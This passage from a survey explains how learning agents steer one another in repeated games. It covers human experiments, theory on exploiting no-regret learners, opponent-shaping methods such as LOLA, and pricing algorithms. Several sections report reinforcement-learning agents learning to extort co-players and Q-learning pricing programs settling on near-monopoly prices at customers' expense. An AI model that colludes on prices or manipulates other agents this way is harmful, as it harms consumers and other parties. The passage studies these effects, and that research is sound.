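The equilibrium was the only outcome worth teaching in these games. To find out what people teach when they have a choice, Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed three other experiments. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, had students in Paris play this game for 30 rounds:

| | Y | Z | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Y** | 10, 20 | 44, 46 | 35, 40 |
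| **Z** | 30, 60 | 40, 52 | 40, 52 |
| **X** | 22, 46 | 40, 52 | 40, 52 |

The game has three equilibria in fixed actions. The row player prefers (Y, Z), the column player prefers (Z, Y), and (X, X) is a compromise. Each player therefore wants to play Y while the other gives in and plays Z. Either player earns 14 more a round by getting their own way than by giving in. If both insist on Y, the row player earns 20 less than by giving in, and the column player 26 less.

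By the strict definition, only 3 of 17 fixed pairs had converged after 20 rounds, and 9 after 30. Five of those nine converged to the row player's preferred equilibrium, four to the column player's and none to the compromise. Terracol and Vaksmann count a pair as converged if one equilibrium was the majority outcome in the last five rounds. By that measure, six pairs converged to the row player's preferred equilibrium, six to the column player's and two to the compromise, and three didn't converge.

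Part of the delay probably arose because the players were trying to teach each other to play different equilibria, though the game also differs from the earlier ones in other ways. Pairs that ended at the row player's preferred equilibrium were mostly playing it from round 7, while pairs that ended at the column player's competed for longer before settling. Column players in these slower pairs chose Y against their own beliefs in 26% of rounds, compared with 12% in the other pairs. Persistence seems to have helped them reach their preferred equilibrium, but the evidence is thin, with only six pairs in each group ($p=0.051$).

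Having a fixed partner also changed which equilibrium people reached. Fixed pairs played the column player's preferred equilibrium in 6.2 of 30 rounds on average, compared with 2.8 when partners changed every round. Column players stood to gain 8 a round by moving from the compromise to their preferred equilibrium, compared with 4 for row players. They were also the ones who acted against their beliefs more often with a fixed partner.

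Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Learning and Sophistication in Coordination Games*, varied the incentives to teach directly. Their games had two actions each and two equilibria in fixed actions, and both players preferred (X, X) to (Y, Y). A player's teaching premium is the proportional gain from moving to the better equilibrium,

$$\psi = \frac{u(X,X)-u(Y,Y)}{u(Y,Y)},$$

where a player's own action comes first. If the player thinks the partner will choose X with probability $p$, choosing X instead of Y costs $\theta(0.8-p)$ in the current round, where

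$$\theta = u(X,X)-u(X,Y)+u(Y,Y)-u(Y,X).$$

With $p=0.2$, for example, the row player gives up 3 in a game with $\theta=5$ and 9 in one with $\theta=15$. The researchers changed only the row player's premium and cost:

| Premium $\psi$ | Cost $\theta$ | Row player chose X against own beliefs | Pairs settling at (X, X) | Pairs settling at (Y, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 5 | 38% of rounds | 9 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
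| 2.33 | 15 | 26% | 6 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| 0.67 | 5 | 23% | 8 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| 0.67 | 15 | 17% | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

People taught most when the premium was high and the cost was low, and more pairs reached the better equilibrium under those conditions. But the share of pairs that settled at either equilibrium was between 58% and 71% in all four games, with no clear pattern. In this experiment, stronger incentives to teach seem to have affected which equilibrium pairs reached more than whether they reached one within 20 rounds.

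Teaching can also lead players away from equilibrium. Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012), in *Information and beliefs in a repeated normal-form game*, studied a game whose only equilibrium, (X, X), is worse for both players than (Z, Z). If the column player could commit to an action first and the row player best responded, Z would pay the column player most. In the reanalysis, 7 of 27 fixed pairs settled at (X, X) and 6 at (Z, Z). In all six pairs at (Z, Z), the column player switched in the last round to an action that paid more in that round. Someone watching only the earlier rounds could have concluded that these pairs had settled permanently.

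In the first ten rounds, column players who acted against their beliefs chose Z 85% of the time, compared with 49% for row players. Choosing Z always earns the column player less in the current round than another choice would, so the 85% figure includes rounds after teaching had already succeeded. Even so, the gap between the roles suggests that people teach mainly for their own benefit.

### Teaching people to take turns

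Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied teaching without asking participants for their beliefs. They had 192 people in Hong Kong play a game that can be described as two fishermen choosing between a good spot and a bad one. If both choose the same spot, they share its fish. The good spot always yields more in a single round, so choosing the bad one is a clear sacrifice. If the fishermen take turns at the good spot, like the two drivers at the crossing, they catch more on average than if both always go there.

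In the low-conflict version, each fisherman earns 49 if both choose the good spot. If they split up, the one at the good spot earns 98 and the other earns 42. In the high-conflict version, these payoffs are 60, 120 and 20. Taking turns at the good spot earns each an average of 70 in both versions, which is 21 more than when both choose the good spot in the low-conflict version, but only 10 more in the high-conflict version. A fisherman who leaves the good spot to the other gives up 7 in the low-conflict version and 40 in the high-conflict version. Teaching the other to take turns therefore takes a smaller sacrifice and brings a larger gain when conflict is low.

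Each person played with seven partners in turn, and each match had a one in ten chance of ending after every round. In matches that lasted more than four rounds, 40% of low-conflict pairs took turns, compared with 19% of high-conflict pairs. Among all pairs that took turns, the median time to start was three rounds, which usually meant that one player chose the bad spot in round 1 and the other chose it in round 2.

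People who had learned to take turns often taught it to new partners. Among the pairs that took turns, 42 had an identifiable teacher and only one player who had taken turns before. The experienced player was the teacher in 29 of them. When both players were experienced, every pair whose match lasted more than four rounds took turns.

One teacher alternated for 11 rounds while the partner kept choosing the good spot, and the partner joined in only after the teacher seemed to have given up. The match was long enough for the teacher to make up the lost payoffs, but a teacher can't know this in advance. Cason and colleagues count whoever started alternating first as the teacher, so they also have to infer intentions from behaviour.

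People don't always teach one another, even when they could gain from it. Terracol and Vaksmann discuss an experiment by Dürsch and colleagues with a Cournot game, in which competing firms choose how much to produce. People often tried to teach computer opponents that followed simple learning rules, for example by producing a lot so that the program would learn to produce less. But when Dürsch and colleagues looked at earlier data from people playing against each other, they found adaptive learning and no teaching.

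## Why an agent would teach a learner, and algorithms that do

In the experiments, people gave up money to steer their partners mainly when they stood to gain from it. An agent that faces an uncoupled learner has the same motive in a wide range of games, because the learner can't tell whether the agent's behaviour reflects its real payoffs. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, shows this with two small games. We can think of the players, Rowena and Colin, as firms that choose how much to produce. In the first game, Rowena's payoff comes first in each cell:

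| | Colin: low | Colin: medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: medium** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Rowena: high** | 17, 7 | 14, 6 |

High output always pays Rowena more, and Colin's best response to it is low output. The only equilibrium therefore gives her 17 and him 7. The second game changes only what Rowena earns from high output:

| | Colin: low | Colin: medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: medium** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
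| **Rowena: high** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Now medium output always pays her more, Colin's best response is also medium, and each earns 13 in equilibrium.

Colin's payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule he can learn to play them differently only if Rowena behaves differently. If she plays the second game exactly as she would play the first, he ends up at low output. She then earns 15 instead of 13, and he earns 7 instead of 13. This outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium of the second game, because Rowena could earn 16 by switching to medium output. Play still settles there as reliably as in the first game.

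Teaching can also make play settle sooner. Suppose Colin uses Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule, in which a player randomises until play repeats and its own action is a best response. If Rowena uses the rule too, they take about 20 rounds on average to settle on the equilibrium of the second game. If she instead produces high output in every round, Colin settles on low output after six rounds on average, because only one player is searching. Producing medium output in every round would lead him to the equilibrium just as fast, but Rowena earns more by committing to high output.

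Schipper proves that similar opportunities are common. For almost any two-player game with an equilibrium in fixed actions, we can change Rowena's payoffs, without changing Colin's, so that the action she would most like to commit to becomes strictly dominant. If she acts as if she had those payoffs, she gets her Stackelberg payoff, which is what she would earn by committing first and letting Colin best respond. Averaged over all such games, that payoff is strictly more than she would earn by following a rule that leads both players to equilibrium.

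### Rules that players would abandon

Suppose the players choose learning rules instead of actions, and each rule's payoff is its long-run average over many games. Schipper's result implies that an uncoupled rule can't be an equilibrium choice if it reaches an equilibrium in fixed actions whenever one exists, because the other player does better by teaching. This still holds if each player has only two actions, if the players are patient but discount the future, or if the rule only has to reach correlated equilibrium. In both of the games above, a single function rises whenever either player improves its own payoff. This structure helps independent learners settle, but it doesn't stop another player from gaining by teaching them.

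Rowena doesn't need to know Colin's payoffs in advance. In one of Schipper's proofs, she pretends to have each possible pattern of best responses in turn, each for a long phase, and observes where play settles. She then picks the pattern that served her best. With three actions each, there are 27 patterns, but three phases would be enough if she pretended that each of her actions in turn was dominant. The proof assumes Colin's rule depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds, so earlier phases don't make him harder to teach. This method lengthens the transition, because Colin has to settle several times before Rowena chooses the final outcome.

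Schipper proves that there are exceptions in two classes of games:

- In some games, deleting weakly dominated actions once is enough to find the solution. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Each player can find its part of an equilibrium from its own payoffs, so there is nothing to teach.
- In common-interest games, one outcome gives both players strictly more than any other. An uncoupled rule can lead them there, and neither player has a reason to steer the other away.

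The first exception disappears if the players' payoffs can vary independently and we add any set of other games that a random draw could produce. A player could also protect itself by computing an equilibrium from both players' payoffs and then ignoring the other player's actions, but such a rule isn't uncoupled. Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players may be another exception, because they converge to an equilibrium of the repeated game, which already allows for attempts to influence later play. But they need a grain of truth in their priors, so Schipper doesn't consider them fully uncoupled.

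### Exploiting a no-regret learner

Schipper also considers a version of matching pennies in which Rowena wins 2 instead of 1 when both players show heads. In equilibrium she still shows heads half the time, but Colin shows heads only two fifths of the time, and she earns 0.2 a round. If she behaves as she would in ordinary matching pennies, Colin still shows heads half the time and she earns 0.25 a round.

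Rowena can earn more if Colin uses a no-regret rule. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a player can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against any such learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated actions. The teacher commits to a mixed strategy that makes the desired response slightly better for the learner than the alternatives. If Rowena shows tails 55% of the time, Colin, who wants the coins to differ, does best by always showing heads. She then earns $0.45 \times 2 - 0.55 = 0.35$ a round. At 51% she would earn 0.47, close to her Stackelberg payoff of 0.5.

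The more profitable strategy takes longer to teach. If Rowena shows tails 55% of the time, Colin loses 0.2 whenever he shows tails, but if she shows it 51% of the time, he loses only 0.04. Under the standard regret bound for multiplicative weights, he could show tails in up to about 1,700 of the first 10,000 rounds at 55% and 8,300 at 51%. These are upper limits, but a learner generally needs more time to detect a smaller difference.

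Deng and colleagues also show that a teacher can't earn more than its Stackelberg payoff in the long run if the learner has only two actions, if the learner's swap regret vanishes, or if the players' payoffs always sum to the same constant. In these constant-sum games, the Stackelberg payoff equals the equilibrium payoff, so a teacher can't gain by moving a no-regret learner away from equilibrium.

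A teacher can earn more against a "mean-based" learner, which nearly always plays an action whose total past payoff is close to the highest. Multiplicative weights is one such rule. In this version of Deng and colleagues' example, the teacher chooses the row:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The teacher's Stackelberg payoff is 0. Suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. During the first half, the learner plays Left and the teacher earns nothing. At the halfway point, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. Left's total then falls by 1 a round and drops below Right's after about five rounds, while Middle's rises by 1 a round and catches up only at the end. The learner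 therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the teacher averages 0.99 a round over the whole game.

The learner has almost no ordinary regret, because no fixed action would have earned it noticeably more. But it would have gained 1 in each of those 495 rounds by playing Middle instead of Right, and this counts as swap regret. That is why the trick doesn't work on learners with vanishing swap regret.

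This kind of teaching works only while the learner is adjusting. If the teacher kept playing Bottom, the learner would switch to Middle and the teacher would lose 2 a round. Deng and colleagues show that finding the best fixed plan amounts to finding the best path along which to steer the learner's running totals. They conjecture that this path is either a short series of phases or a loop whose phases stay the same length or grow by a constant factor. If the teacher followed such a loop, play would never settle, much as in Shapley's game. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) study how hard it is to compute good strategies against such learners.

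A third party can also do the teaching. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies a third party who has more tools than an ordinary player, including payments and advice to the players.

### One patient player in a population

Teaching can be worthwhile even in a large population, where players rarely meet the same partner twice, although theorists often assume it is pointless there. As Schipper recounts, Glenn Ellison showed in 1997 that one rational player can move a population of players who use fictitious play to the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-action coordination game. The risk-dominant action is the better choice against someone equally likely to take either action.

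One player's behaviour can spread through a population. Suppose players meet in pairs and earn 2 each if they match on A, 1 each if they match on B, and nothing otherwise. A is the best response if the chance of meeting an A player is above 1/3. Everyone starts at B, remembers only their last two partners, and best responds to what those partners did, so one A partner out of two is enough to make them play A. One patient player switches to A and gives up 1 a round. Anyone who meets this player plays A for the next two rounds and passes the behaviour on to two more partners. While A players are still rare, their number grows by about 60% a round, so A takes only about 14 more rounds to spread through a population a thousand times larger.

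Ellison also gave a three-action example in which teaching can become more effective as the population grows. Schipper concludes that a large population isn't enough to rule out teaching.

### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Teaching can also be part of an agent's learning rule. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA, in which an agent takes account of how its own behaviour will change the other agent's next update. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. A naive gradient learner changes $\theta^1$ by $\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1$, where $\delta$ is its step size, and treats $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent expects the other agent to take a naive step of its own,

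$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

and tries to increase its return after that step. If the step is small,

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Agent 1 can influence $\Delta\theta^2$ because its own policy affects $V^2$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$, while holding $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ fixed in the last term, gives the LOLA update:

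$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 .$$

The new second term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can affect the direction in which agent 2 learns. LOLA isn't uncoupled, because this term depends on the other agent's payoffs. Basic LOLA also requires access to the other agent's parameters.

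Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Across 50 training runs with exact gradients, LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat with probability 81.0% and averaged −1.06 a round. Pairs of naive learners played it with probability 20.8% and averaged −1.98. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA pairs played the equilibrium with probability 98.8%, and naive pairs with probability zero. When LOLA agents estimated their gradients from sampled games, their prisoner's dilemma results fell to 66.4% and −1.17.

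Foerster and colleagues also checked whether an agent would want to adopt LOLA:

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner earns** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent earns** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A LOLA agent does better than a naive learner against either opponent. A more sophisticated agent that expects its opponent to use LOLA earns only −1.17 against a LOLA agent. LOLA therefore passes Schipper's test, but only among three gradient-based rules in one game. Foerster and colleagues note that an opponent using a broader search might still exploit it.

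These results showed that teaching could be part of gradient learning, but the games were small. In the Coin Game, where agents move around a grid and can collect their own coins or the other agent's, LOLA agents collected their own about 80% of the time. The figure fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour.

### Faster in one game, slower in another

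The LOLA term has opposite effects on speed in matching pennies and in a market. In matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ again be the distances of the players' probabilities of heads from one half. With step size $s$, the LOLA updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + s(4y_t - 16\eta x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - s(4x_t + 16\eta y_t).$$

The new terms pull both players' probabilities towards one half, because each player anticipates that the other would learn to exploit any other value. With $s = \eta = 0.05$, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 2% a step, whereas under ordinary gradient ascent it grows by about 2%. If only one player uses LOLA with these settings, the new terms exactly cancel the outward drift and the players circle the equilibrium forever. Play converges only if both players use LOLA, or if a single LOLA player uses a larger $\eta$.

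Schipper's second game is a rounded version of a textbook market. The price is 10.9 minus total output, and each unit costs 0.1 to make, so a firm that produces $q_1$ against a competitor's $q_2$ earns $(10.8 - q_1 - q_2)q_1$. Two naive gradient learners settle at the equilibrium, where each produces 3.6 and earns about 13. For a LOLA firm, the direction of learning is

$$10.8 - 2q_1 - q_2 + \eta q_1 .$$

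The last term pushes the firm's output up, because its competitor learns to produce less when the firm produces more. With $\eta = 0.5$, a LOLA firm facing a naive one settles at 5.4 and its competitor at 2.7, which is exactly the Stackelberg outcome. Their profits are about 14.6 and 7.3. The slowest part of the adjustment takes about 40% longer than it does between two naive learners.

If both firms use LOLA, each produces 4.32 and earns about 9.3, so both do worse than if neither had tried to teach. Differences between their outputs also shrink only half as fast as they do between naive learners. With $\eta = 1$ they don't shrink at all, and the firms can settle at any split of a total output of 10.8, where the price equals the cost and neither earns anything.

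In matching pennies, neither player can gain in the long run by moving a no-regret learner away from equilibrium, and the LOLA term is zero at equilibrium. In the market, each firm would profit if the other produced less, so the LOLA term is positive at equilibrium and pushes both firms away from it.

*COLA* (2022) describes a known flaw in LOLA, which can fail to preserve stable points where naive learners would settle. A LOLA agent behaves "arrogantly" in that it expects to shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to the opponent's own shaping. COLA's remedy is to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Another remedy, stable opponent shaping, combines LOLA with a more stable look-ahead method that, according to *LOQA* (2024), has strong convergence guarantees.

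### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, developed a method that doesn't need the other agent's parameters or learning rule. They treat a long series of games as one large episode. A naive learner updates its policy after each batch of $B$ parallel games, while the learning-aware agent updates only at the end of the series. Until then, it bases its actions on the long history of games, which lets it observe how the learner changes.

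The main difficulty is deciding how much credit an action should get for later rewards. An action in game $b$ affects the rest of that game directly, and it also affects the learner's next update, which changes all $B$ games that follow. The method therefore credits each action with

$$\frac{1}{B}\left[R_b^{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_{b'}^{\text{later}}\right],$$

where $R_b^{\text{now}}$ is the reward from the rest of the current game and $R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is the reward from all later games in series $b'$. An earlier method gave too much weight to the current game. With the same kind of neural network, groups trained by that method fell into mutual defection.

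In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the other agent's best choice but gives the extorting agent the larger share of the gains. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each taught the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated. Teaching by both sides led to a better outcome for them here, whereas in the market it made both worse off.

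Across 32 runs, mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners, no one updates during an episode, so the agents can't see how their behaviour affects another agent's learning. In a mixed group, the naive learners give the learning-aware agents a reason to stop defecting, and the other learning-aware agents give them a reason to stop extorting.

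Meulemans and colleagues used the same idea to explain LOLA's earlier success. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled policy stays close to the opponent's real one, so the agent takes account of the opponent's own strategy. If it looks 20 steps ahead, the modeled policy moves far from the real one, and the agents try to extort each other and earn little. Adding a naive gradient term to the update improved their results.

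They also trained agents in a simplified version of the game CleanUp, where players collect apples that grow faster if someone cleans a polluted river. Players can also briefly freeze each other. Learning-aware agents that trained in mixed groups shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. The reported comparisons mainly cover rewards and behaviour, so they don't show that teaching makes agents settle faster.

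### Looking further ahead during training

Longer look-ahead helped in a different method, rational policy gradient. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents this method for training robust agents. One way to make an agent robust is to train it with an adversary that looks for its weaknesses. In a cooperative game, though, the adversary can sabotage the task, which teaches the agent nothing useful. Rational policy gradient therefore requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to some policy that a partner could play.

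To enforce this, they train the adversary with a separate partner called a manipulator. The adversary only tries to maximise its own reward with this partner, while the manipulator tries to teach it behaviour that exposes weaknesses in the agent under test. Each update has four steps:

1. Copies of the adversary and the agent under test take $N$ ordinary learning steps.
2. The updated copies play each other, which shows how well the manipulator's teaching would work.
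3. The manipulator adjusts its policy using a gradient traced back through all $N$ steps.
4. The real adversary and agent each take one ordinary learning step.

The researchers discard the manipulator after training. In one small game, the agent under test chooses between two actions, each of which suits a different action by its partner. Its behaviour oscillated with a short look-ahead, but with a long enough one it settled on choosing each action half the time, an equilibrium that is otherwise unstable. In rock–paper–scissors, the players also oscillated with a short look-ahead, but they settled on playing each action a third of the time when the look-ahead was longer than about eight steps.

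Lauffer and colleagues suggest that the manipulator can predict how the other agent would respond to a deviation, and so can see that deviating would eventually backfire. This resembles the pull towards the centre in matching pennies. It also helps that the manipulator is right to assume the other learners take ordinary learning steps, whereas a LOLA agent makes the same assumption about an opponent that is itself trying to teach.

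These results are experimental, and the method isn't formally guaranteed to converge to rational policies. It also needs large batches of games because its gradient estimates are noisy. Adding manipulators to one existing training method made training about three times slower in real time, so settling in fewer updates might not save time overall.

### Teaching agents that learn within a game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can learn to teach without a special mechanism for predicting updates. The agents use neural networks that read the whole history of a game, so they can adapt to an opponent during the game without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. An agent can therefore be a follower within a game while ordinary training slowly makes it a better teacher.

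Weis and colleagues trained pairs of agents on prisoner's dilemma games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against the other learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies that responded only to the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. The researchers tried a standard reinforcement learning method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), and a new method in which a network predicts the next 15 rounds and the agent favours actions with better predicted results. Both methods led to cooperation between the learning agents across ten runs.

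Cooperation disappeared when the researchers removed the fixed opponents or told the agents whom they were facing. In either case the agents no longer had to work out an opponent's strategy during the game, and they ended up defecting. The researchers then tested their explanation in three stages:

1. They trained an agent against only the fixed strategies. It learned to identify each one and move towards a best response within a single game.
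2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its ability to adapt. With A2C the extorting agent earned about 1.25, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation pays.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within games, and training then reinforced this behaviour.

The result is harder to interpret as convergence to a Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier one. Weis and colleagues use 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, and they consider this adequate for networks this small.

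The third stage was also less stable with A2C. Pairs of extorting agents first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

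## What pricing algorithms and language-model agents settle on

When a game has several equilibria, agents that converge can settle on any of them. Charging the competitive price forever is an equilibrium for the two shops that reset their prices every hour. Charging the monopoly price is also an equilibrium, if the shops are patient and each would answer a price cut with cuts of its own. Many prices in between are equilibria too. Customers would pay very different amounts in each, so economists have run experiments to see which ones pricing software reaches.

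### Two Q-learners in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that each used Q-learning to set prices. The firms sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. The single-round equilibrium price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, was about 1.93. Each program chose from 15 prices and saw both firms' prices from the previous period, so it had to learn 3,375 values across 225 states. In period $t$ it chose a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, so it experimented less over time.

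The researchers counted a pair as settled once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Pairs were not guaranteed to settle, but nearly all did. Settling took about 400,000 periods when the programs experimented little and several million when they experimented a lot. With settings in the middle of the range, it took 850,000 periods on average, and by then each program was experimenting only about once in 1,800 periods.

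To measure where the pairs settled, the researchers used the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the profit in the single-round equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. Average gains ranged from 70% to 90% across the settings. With the settings they studied most closely, the average was 85%, so each firm earned about 0.32 a period, compared with 0.22 in the single-round equilibrium and 0.34 under monopoly. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

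They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both firms had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in response, however large the first cut was. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When programs had no memory, or gave little weight to future profits, they learned to price close to the single-round equilibrium.

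In about half the sessions, each program played an exact best response to the other along the path they followed, so they had reached a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the rest they came close, and the average shortfall over all sessions was 0.2%. But the programs rarely responded optimally in situations that no longer came up. In about a third of sessions, prices cycled instead of staying constant.

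### Whether learning this slow matters

At one price change an hour, 850,000 periods take 97 years, and at one every five minutes they take eight. In *Artificial Collusion*, first released in 2022, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue there is no immediate reason for alarm. They point out in the journal version that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. Competitors would also have to commit to the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. They would have to keep using the algorithm even though the first alternative rule the researchers tried outperformed it. Firms that managed all this would probably have needed an explicit agreement, which competition law already covers.

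Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the timescale is an open issue, but profits, they note, start to rise long before the programs settle. Firms could also train their software in simulation before using it. To test how useful that would be, the researchers paired settled programs with new partners. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with a particular partner. Most of the gain returned in less than a tenth of the original time, though this could still take years for shops that set prices hourly.

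The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in their summary *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe four signs of adoption, including more frequent price changes and faster responses to competitors. Assad, Clark and colleagues counted a station as an adopter if at least two signs appeared within four weeks of each other, and about 20% of stations met this test. Because stations might adopt software for reasons that also affect their margins, the study used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

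Adopting pricing algorithms raised stations' margins by roughly 15%, and the effect was much stronger at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. Adopters in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

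In working-paper versions of the study, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. We would expect this delay if the software had to learn, though managers might also have changed its settings gradually. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes about 3,700 changes in a year, and the Q-learners needed over 200 times as many. If the stations' software learned to keep prices high, it learned much faster than a Q-learner starting from nothing. That is plausible, since Clark and Ershov report that such software begins by training on historical data. But the study can't show what the programs learned, because the researchers never saw them.

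### High prices from poor learning

High prices don't prove that firms are deterring each other from cutting them. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, Q-learners chose how much to produce and held back output, which raised prices. They held back even more when they had no memory and cared only about the current period, and under those conditions a threat of punishment couldn't have influenced them.

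One cause of such mistakes is that learners stop trying an action after unlucky results. Suppose a small order always earns a trader 1, while a large one earns 3.2 or −0.8 with equal probability, or 1.2 on average. The trader tries each once and then always picks the one with the better average so far. Half the time, the first large order loses money and the trader never places another, so it never learns that large orders are better on average. Even if the first large order does well, later losses can still make the trader switch to small orders.

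Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether two Q-learning traders in a simulated financial market would punish each other for breaking a cartel. The traders were given an asset's value and chose how much to trade. Large orders moved the price against both of them, so they could earn more if both held back. Their trading ended up 86% of the way from the equilibrium level to the cartel level. But when one trader was made to trade more aggressively, the other didn't react, and the deviating trader gained 23% of a period's equilibrium profit. Traders programmed to value only the current period's profit held back even more. The traders didn't hold back when they also learned from what their other possible orders would have earned.

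The same kind of test gave the opposite result for Q-learners in the pricing game. When one cut its price, the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first one lost money. In this market, a firm that considers only current profit would match just 29–44% of a price cut, so the Q-learners' much larger response is evidence of punishment. The same algorithm therefore learned a strategy that supports high profits in the pricing game but got similar results by mistake in the other market.

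### How experimentation selects an equilibrium

Even when agents do learn equilibrium strategies, something has to determine which equilibrium they reach. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, propose a mechanism in which agents experiment more when they are doing badly. Each agent holds a belief about the others' policies and plays close to a best response to it. Learning takes place in long phases:

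1. All agents keep their policies fixed and collect observations.
2. At the end of the phase, each agent, with some fixed probability, tests whether its belief fits what it saw.
3. If the belief fails the test, the agent draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the agent still draws a new one with probability $\xi^{f(V)}$, where $V$ is the long-run payoff it expects, $f$ is an increasing function and $\xi$ is a small number.

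Suppose two firms can settle at a competitive equilibrium worth 1 to each or a collusive one worth 2 to each. With $f(V)=V$ and $\xi=0.01$, when a firm tests its belief, it experiments 1% of the time at the competitive equilibrium but only 0.01% of the time at the collusive one. The firms therefore leave the competitive equilibrium far more often. An equilibrium worth 5 to one firm and 1 to the other would also be fragile, because the firm earning 1 would keep experimenting.

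As $\xi$ goes to zero, the agents spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria where the worst-off agent does as well as possible. Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough of the past and observe one another accurately, then in every outcome that survives in the long run, the lowest-earning firm makes more than the lowest-earning firm would in the single-round equilibrium. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Longer memories never hurt the worst-off firm in this model, because firms can ignore the extra information.

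The experimentation rule also affects which firms benefit. A firm that experiments more at a given payoff can steer the group towards equilibria that pay it more, so choosing such a rule could be a form of teaching.

The result concerns the very long run, and the selection is strongest when experiments are rarest. In the example, two firms at the competitive equilibrium would wait on average at least 50 phases before either experimented, or at least 5,000 with $\xi=0.0001$. The mechanism doesn't directly explain Calvano and colleagues' results, because their Q-learners reduced experimentation on a fixed schedule regardless of how much they earned.

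### Language models and regret

Researchers have also built pricing agents from large language models. In most of these experiments, the agent learns only in context, from text containing past results and sometimes its own notes. It also starts with what it learned in training, so its first price isn't random.

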